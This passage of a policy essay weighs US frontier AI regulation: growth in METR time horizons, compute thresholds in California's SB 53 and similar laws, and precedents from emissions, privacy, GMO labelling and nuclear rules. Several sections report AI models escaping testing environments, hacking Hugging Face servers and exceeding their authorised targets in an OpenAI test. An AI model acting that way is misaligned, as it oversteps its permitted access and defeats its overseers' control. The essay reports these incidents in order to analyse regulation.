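| A year for a statute, then a year until developers must publish frameworks | 6.7 | About 100 times | 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work |

If Congress passed a law on 6 December 2027 and officials met the deadline, the rules would be ready by 3 June 2028.

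These results depend heavily on the doubling rate. Growth from one hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026 implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, and at that rate the 18-month delay would bring 19-fold growth instead of 30-fold. Progress could slow, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

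### Why longer tasks do not measure danger

A model with 30 times the time horizon is not 30 times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. The time horizon also depends on how reliable a model has to be. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo.

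The measure also gives little information about work outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common use of the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace many office workers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

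This limits how well lawmakers can judge catastrophic risk from the time horizon. Breaking into a computer network is a software task with an obvious test of success, so the measure is probably a fair guide to hacking ability. Making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, which the measure leaves out. A model's danger also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work, and how fast defenders repair their systems. A doubling of the time horizon might add almost no danger, or it might help an attacker past the only step that had been too hard.

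The calculation is still useful for planning. Officials who write rules with the models of December 2026 in mind will probably have to apply them to much more capable ones.

### Which rules applied in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. If the model was above the computing threshold, SB 53 required a transparency report, but Anthropic could have complied and released the model to everyone the same day. The government's export directive did bind the company two months later, in June, but it applied to access by people who were not US citizens.

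SB 53 also did not cover the year's best-known incident. In July OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two of its models had broken out of their testing environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Without a death or injury, the New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either, though the FRONTIER Act probably would have.

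European law did apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that similar future incidents may not be. The Act covers American developers that offer their models in Europe, and CSIS finds that it reaches more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But developers report to European officials, who have no duty to American officials and cannot protect an American company from the next attack.

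Liability also constrains developers. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). Such a suit has some advantages over the frontier laws, since general law has no computing threshold and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But Bonta sued about four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the case could take years. The prospect of liability may make developers more careful, but it doesn't establish in advance which precautions are enough.

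The remaining protection is what companies choose to do. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and its successor never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI made this large improvement without a legal order. But it also designed the test, ran it and chose to publish the result, and no law would have required it to disclose a bad one.

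These cases were not isolated. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

California responded faster than Congress. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026), a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).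 The resulting recommendations of 18 November would expand incident reporting and require companies to prepare a verified way to contain or shut down their models. Because these are only recommendations, OpenAI would still not have to report the same attack to California if it happened again in December.

### Models below the computing threshold

Passing a law sooner would not help with models that the law does not cover. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, were trained with fewer.

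Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same computing. If, hypothetically, better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with about 7 × 10^25 a year later. The frontier laws would not apply to the new model.

The result does not depend on how each law counts computing. Developers train a model in several stages, and a law that counted only the first would miss much of the work. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A reply to that post notes that Mythos and Fable may still have exceeded the threshold.

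| Law or bill | Threshold | Computing that counts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training and later fine-tuning | The legislature, with advice from the state's technology department |
| New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Same | Ordinarily the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Original training and any later "substantial modification" | The Under Secretary can raise it, but only Congress can lower it |
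| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training | The European Commission, which can also designate smaller models |

The FRONTIER Act might count slightly less computing than the state laws do, because the Under Secretary would first have to decide what makes a modification substantial.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still have some duties under these laws. But the laws require transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a highly capable model below the threshold without a report, and a rival that had never crossed the threshold would have no duties under these laws.

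Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models are covered. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. A state attorney general who relied on those estimates could demand a report the developer did not owe. If the estimates were too low, she might not notice that a developer had crossed the threshold.

In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, but the final law left such changes to the legislature. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules that could adapt,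 but the threshold in SB 53, which he signed, is harder to change than SB 1047's would have been.

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold, but it has a drawback. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers while giving the best-funded companies an edge. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, because most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's concern about smaller developers is still reasonable, but legislators could address it by keeping a revenue or spending test for the most expensive duties.

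A lower number would also become outdated as algorithms improved. Legislators could instead measure what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

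The European approach is more practical for a statute. An American law could keep a computing threshold as the default and let officials add a smaller model if tests showed it was as dangerous as the models already covered. Those officials would need good testers and clear criteria, and the developer would need a way to appeal. Congress or a state could write such a law. Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave these smaller models uncovered.

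### The case for waiting

There are reasonable arguments against legislating quickly. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Newsom argued for evidence in 2024, when he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

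The computing threshold illustrates the danger of acting early, but delay did not fix it. In 2024 it seemed a reasonable proxy for a model's ability. Three states have since written it into law, and by the end of 2026 it excluded most of the new models from a leading developer. Legislators had an extra year after the veto and still chose the same threshold.

Waiting is most valuable when a bad rule would be hard to repeal and the delay will bring new evidence. Suppose, for example, that a safety rule is equally likely to have a net benefit of $200 million a year or a net cost of $100 million a year. Legislators care about the next ten years, and one year is enough to find out which outcome is correct.

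| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, and repeal the rule after a year if it is useless | ½ × 2,000 − ½ × 100 | $950 million |
| Wait a year for evidence, then act only if the rule is useful | ½ × 1,800 | $900 million |
| Act now with a rule that nobody can repeal | ½ × 2,000 − ½ × 1,000 | $500 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then pass the same permanent rule | ½ × 1,800 − ½ × 900 | $450 million |

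Waiting for evidence is worth $400 million more than acting at once if the rule is permanent, but acting now is slightly better if legislators can easily repeal it. Waiting without learning anything is the worst choice. The numbers are invented and leave out the small chance of a catastrophe during the year of waiting. Including that chance would favour acting sooner.

There is little reason to delay a duty to report incidents, because it is cheap, easy to amend and gives legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. Ziosi and colleagues similarly defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert report on which the law drew, so they are not entirely detached. The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in their argument. It was the kind of event legislators needed to know about, but the law did not require a report on it,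 and the evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure instead.

The case for waiting is stronger for a licence or a ban on releases, which could keep a useful model off the market for months. It is stronger still for a permanent federal ceiling on state rules, because Congress rarely revises its technology laws and the states could not correct its mistakes. An expiry date would reduce the risk of lasting mistakes without requiring Congress to wait.

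Opponents of SB 1047 can also fairly doubt that it would have prevented any harm so far. No known incident in 2025 or 2026 came close to the scale of harm it targeted. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill. If OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered, the bill's safety protocol and shutdown requirement might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but a company with a shutdown switch can still notice too late that it needs to use it.

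SB 1047 would more probably have changed what the government knew. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. If the attack met that definition, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general. OpenAI soon made the attack public anyway, so a compulsory report might have added little in this case. It would have mattered much more for any similar incident that a developer kept quiet, and without a duty to report, nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there have been.

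## Lessons from earlier technologies

California limited car exhaust before Congress did. When other states considered limits too, carmakers asked for a national standard. Vermont required food companies to label genetically modified ingredients, and Congress overrode the law within a month of its taking effect. California gave its residents broad rights over their personal data in 2018, and Congress still hasn't passed an equivalent. These cases, along with nuclear power, offer some evidence on how long a federal frontier AI law might take and how much power it would leave the states.

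### Why Congress has overridden states before

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2025, examines why Congress took control of regulating air travel, nutrition labels, vehicle emissions, genetically modified food, medicines and nuclear power, and whether the same reasons apply to AI. The study is a narrative history and doesn't try to list every technology on which Congress might have acted.

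They find that Congress has replaced state laws for three main reasons: to stop conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state that was setting policy for everyone, or to use expertise that the federal government could best provide. They also find that Congress rarely takes over a whole subject, and that it usually acts when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear many state laws more than one federal law. The best time to act seems to be after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched.

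Congress normally replaces the state laws it cancels, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. They write that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private parties involved, which raises doubt about the legality of a moratorium that only blocks state AI laws. But one of their examples partly supports the case for light regulation. In 1978 Congress cut back its economic regulation of airlines and barred states from making rules on "rates, routes, or services". Federal safety rules remained, so the closest AI equivalent would be a law that left companies' prices and products unregulated but kept duties on catastrophic risk.

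Fu and Phillips-Robins applied these lessons to AI and found little need for broad preemption. State laws on model development did not yet conflict, and no other state had copied Colorado's demanding law. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, starting with national security and perhaps transparency. Events have mostly supported their view so far. Colorado repealed its law, New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the three state frontier laws share a template.

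Congress acted on all six of their subjects. Privacy also belongs in the comparison because Congress has repeatedly tried and failed to pass a general privacy law.

| Subject | First state law | Federal law | Power left to the states | Federal standard compared with the best state one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | California, 1959 | Standards authorised in 1965, state standards overridden in 1967 | California can set its own with a waiver, and other states can copy them | Usually weaker |
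| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | None after eight years | All of it | Weaker in the 2026 bill |
| Labels on modified food | Vermont, 2014 | 2016 | None over these labels | Weaker |
| Nuclear safety | None before federal control | From the 1940s | Licensing of some materials, by agreement | No earlier state standard |

### Vehicle emissions

In 1959 California ordered its public health director to set limits on exhaust, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Carmakers opposed the state's rules, then argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need such rules. They began asking for national standards a few years later, when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and in 1967 stopped states from setting standards for new vehicles.

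California's members of Congress negotiated an exception. The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted emissions standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The state must determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant the waiver unless it makes one of three findings:

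- California's determination was arbitrary.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the federal provision on matters such as technical feasibility and the time manufacturers need.

California has received more than 100 waivers. By early 2025, the EPA had refused only one request (in 2008) and withdrawn only one waiver (in 2019).

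Other states may adopt standards identical to California's if they give manufacturers at least two years' notice, but they cannot write their own. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, which Fu and Phillips-Robins say the industry learned to live with.

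State law clearly hastened federal law on car emissions, but California's rules alone were not enough. Automakers changed their position when other states looked likely to follow. The federal standard has usually been weaker than California's, though Congress started ambitiously in 1970 by ordering a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975. Congress and federal officials then postponed the deadlines several times, as the court recounts in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, while California obtained permission for stricter standards.

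The exception lasted for decades, but it depends on federal permission. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three of California's waivers as "rules", according to the court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. The label mattered because the Congressional Review Act lets the Senate repeal a federal rule by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress repealed the three waivers, including one that California had relied on for its plan to ban petrol-powered vehicles after 2035. President Trump signed the repeals in June 2025, and a group of states sued the same day. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards (California v. United States, N.D. Cal., 3:25-cv-04966)* lists the main filings.

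On 12 June 2026 the EPA announced that it was sending Congress four more waivers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). California sued again, and on 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, ruled that the agency had acted improperly. The administration appealed two weeks later (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In November the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and several colleagues asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. In any case, the Senate has effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers, according to Shepardson (2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

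The California Attorney General wants federal emissions limits to serve as a minimum that states can exceed. The Clean Air Act waiver never fully achieved that, because California always had to ask for federal permission before exceeding the minimum. An AI law that let states exceed a federal minimum without asking would give them more security, because no agency could withdraw that power and Congress would normally need 60 Senate votes to remove it.

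### Consumer privacy

LaCasse reports in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* that 22 states had general privacy laws by June 2026. Congress has considered three main privacy bills since 2022. ITIF, a technology think tank that wants Congress to override the state laws, describes the bills' differences in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026).

| Bill | Personal data a company may collect | Lawsuits by individuals | Effect on state laws |
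|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | What is "necessary and proportionate" to a particular product or service | Some | Preempts them, with exceptions |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Same | Some | Preempts them, with exceptions |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | What is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes the company discloses | None | Preempts them fully |

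Federal attempts to pass a privacy law have stalled largely over preemption and individuals' right to sue, according to ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal* (2026). House Republicans introduced the latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April without Democratic support. The law firm Venable wrote in *SECURE Data Act* (2026) that the bill had momentum that could carry it through Congress. But the Democrats on the subcommittee all opposed it at its first hearing on 3 June, and the Miami Herald reported that the committee had not yet announced plans to take it further. No committee vote appears to have followed, and the bill will lapse in January.

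State laws probably made a federal law harder to pass. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the hearing that earlier attempts may have been easier because fewer states had laws. Each new law gives residents rights they could lose, and some create officials who will defend those rights. The board of California's privacy agency, for example, has directed it since 2022 to oppose any federal bill that would preempt Californians' rights. But the parties would have disagreed about lawsuits even if no state had acted, so state laws explain only part of the delay.

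The similarity of the laws may have contributed too. Goodloe said that 21 of the 22 shared a core structure, which makes the patchwork easier to tolerate. She warned that about 30 amendments were starting to make the laws diverge. State legislators also gave Congress a text to work from, since the 2026 bill largely follows Kentucky's law.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds the bill consistently narrower than California's law, but the bill would limit data collection in ways that Iowa's and Utah's laws do not, and create a national register of data brokers. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was therefore exaggerating when she called its standard "weaker than the weakest state law". However, the bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which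 could include Illinois's law on biometric data and Washington's on health data.

The federal bills became weaker as state laws multiplied, more likely because of a change in who wrote the bills than because of the state laws. Members of both parties worked on the 2022 and 2024 bills, while Republicans wrote the 2026 bill alone. Whether waiting produces a stronger federal law therefore depends on who controls Congress when it acts.

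### Labels on genetically modified food

Supporters of mandatory labels for genetically engineered food spent more than a decade seeking a federal rule, according to The National Provisioner (2016), a meat-industry magazine. They then turned to the states. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014 that took effect on 1 July 2016. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it covered packaged food with more than 0.9 percent genetically engineered material by weight, but exempted most meat and poultry, among other products.

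Food companies had reason to expect more state labelling laws. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start once neighbouring states joined them, and 14 other states were considering bills, according to JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond*. President Obama signed a federal labelling law on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's took effect.

Vermont's labelling law hastened the federal one and probably strengthened it. In 2015 the House passed a bill for a voluntary national labelling programme, but the 2016 federal law made disclosure compulsory. Fu and Phillips-Robins still judge the federal standard far weaker than Vermont's. They also note that experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, so Congress gave up little safety by overriding Vermont. Legislators could not assume the same if they overrode a state law on stolen model weights.

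The federal law forbade states to "continue in effect" their own rules, as quoted in Keller and Heckman's *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law*. That wording leaves much less room for argument than the FRONTIER Act's ban on "new" obligations. Vermont stopped enforcing its law on 2 August 2016. The Agriculture Department had two years to draft the replacement rules, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020). It published them in 2018, and companies had until 2022 to comply. Vermont shoppers therefore went more than five years without either mandatory state labels or a federal rule in full operation.

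An appeals court ruled against parts of the federal rules in October 2025, according to Eichenberger of the National Agricultural Law Center. The court found that the department had wrongly excluded highly refined foods merely because tests could not detect modified material in them. It also found that the department had let companies use digital links and text messages that gave shoppers inadequate access to the information. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026) reports that the government plans to have new rules on refined foods take effect in January 2028. It wants until January 2029 to end the faulty disclosure methods, more than 12 years after Congress cancelled Vermont's law.

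In testimony to the House defending Vermont's law, Daloz (2015) argued that states develop and test policies that Congress later adopts if they are "given time to mature". Vermont's law was in effect for only about a month, so researchers had almost no chance to find out whether its labels helped or confused shoppers, and Congress lost most of the value of the experiment.

Nutrition labels are a more encouraging precedent for a federal ceiling. In the late 1980s many states considered labelling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. The first Bush administration was sceptical, and state leaders feared weak federal rules. Congress won support by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers states a similar arrangement, so the precedent supports the bill if its rules prove equally tough.

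### Nuclear materials

Nuclear safety regulation developed differently because the federal government controlled the technology before states could regulate it. After the Second World War, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to promote and regulate nuclear technology. A fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 added to safety concerns, and Congress later gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. State law did not affect when federal control began, and there were no earlier state standards for federal rules to weaken.

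Since 1959, states have been able to take over the licensing of some radioactive materials, such as those that hospitals and factories use, by signing an agreement with the federal regulator. A state's programme must be adequate and compatible with the federal one. The federal regulator keeps control of nuclear power plants.

The nuclear case also suggests that a federal department that promotes an industry may regulate it too gently, while a separate federal regulator may be too strict. The FRONTIER Act would give most frontier regulation to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse two separate regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. AI companies that ask for a single federal regulator could face more delay than they expect.

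### How well the cases fit frontier AI

Carmakers and food companies wanted national rules partly because differing state rules can require different cars or packages. Frontier developers can mostly send similar documents to every state, so they have less reason than carmakers had to accept strict federal duties in return for uniformity, unless a state starts regulating the models themselves. The small number of developers could make a deal easier to negotiate, but it also weakens the argument that Congress must spare thousands of businesses from complying with differing state laws. That argument is stronger for privacy, where it still has not been enough to pass a bill.

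Congress could borrow the compromise it reached on car emissions by letting California exceed the federal AI standard and letting other states adopt California's standard but not write their own. Developers would then face at most two sets of rules. But Congress gave California its emissions waiver largely because the state's air pollution was exceptional, and a stolen AI model endangers Californians no more than Texans. The better argument for an AI waiver is the one Representative John Moss made for the emissions waiver, when he called California's efforts "a unique laboratory". Another difference is that carmakers could sell different cars in different states, while AI developers sell the same model everywhere. A waiver for rules on training would therefore impose California's choices on Texas, though a waiver for rules on disclosure would not.

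The timetables used for earlier technologies would also be too slow for AI. A state that copies California's vehicle standards must give manufacturers two years' notice. At the recent rate measured by METR, leading models' time horizon would double nearly seven times in those two years. The 2016 food law took about three times as long to reach its compliance date. If Congress replaces the state frontier laws, it has even more reason than it had in 2016 to keep them in force until the federal rules are working.

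Nuclear power is the closest comparison to frontier AI on national security, though a loose one. The federal government initially controlled nuclear materials and most of the knowledge, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. A reactor is also hard to hide, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Officials can tell a hospital's radioactive source from a power plant, which makes it fairly easy to decide what to hand to the states. An AI model's size is a much less reliable guide to its danger, so Congress could instead divide the work by task. Federal agencies would run classified tests, while states would handle registration, whistleblower complaints and breaches of companies' published promises.

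The harm from frontier AI may also spread much further than smog does. Fu and Phillips-Robins start from an economic theory under which regulation should fall to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decisions. No state bears the full effects of its decisions about frontier AI, because a weak law could expose people everywhere to a cyberattack, and a strict one could keep a useful model from people in other states, who had no vote on the law. This makes the case for federal duties stronger than it was for food labels. It does not settle whether states should be able to add to those duties, because Congress can also set them too low.

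### What a few cases can prove

No one can predict from these cases when Congress will act on frontier AI. The delay has ranged from two years for food labels to more than eight for privacy, on which Congress still has not acted. California enacted SB 53 only in September 2025, so Congress could wait several more years without exceeding the delay on privacy.

These cases are also poor evidence of how state laws affect Congress. Congress might have regulated exhaust in the 1960s without California, and it might have failed to pass a privacy law even if no state had one. The cases come from different periods, with different parties in control and different industries lobbying. The Carnegie study also covers only subjects on which Congress acted, so it can describe how preemption happens but cannot estimate how often it fails to happen.

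The idea that there is a best moment for federal action is especially hard to test, because historians can identify that moment only afterwards. Three similar state laws on frontier AI might begin a conflict that pushes companies towards a deal, or a patchwork that companies learn to tolerate.

Some practical lessons depend less on which cases are chosen. Vermont's experience shows that cancelling a state rule before its replacement is ready can leave a gap of several years, and California's shows that a state power is easier to take away if it requires federal permission. Legislators can guard against both problems in the text of a bill, even if AI differs from earlier technologies in other ways.

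The next state frontier AI law could show whether vehicle emissions or privacy is the closer precedent. If that law differs sharply from California's, developers might accept strict federal duties, as automakers did on emissions, or they might just adjust their procedures, as companies did under state privacy laws.
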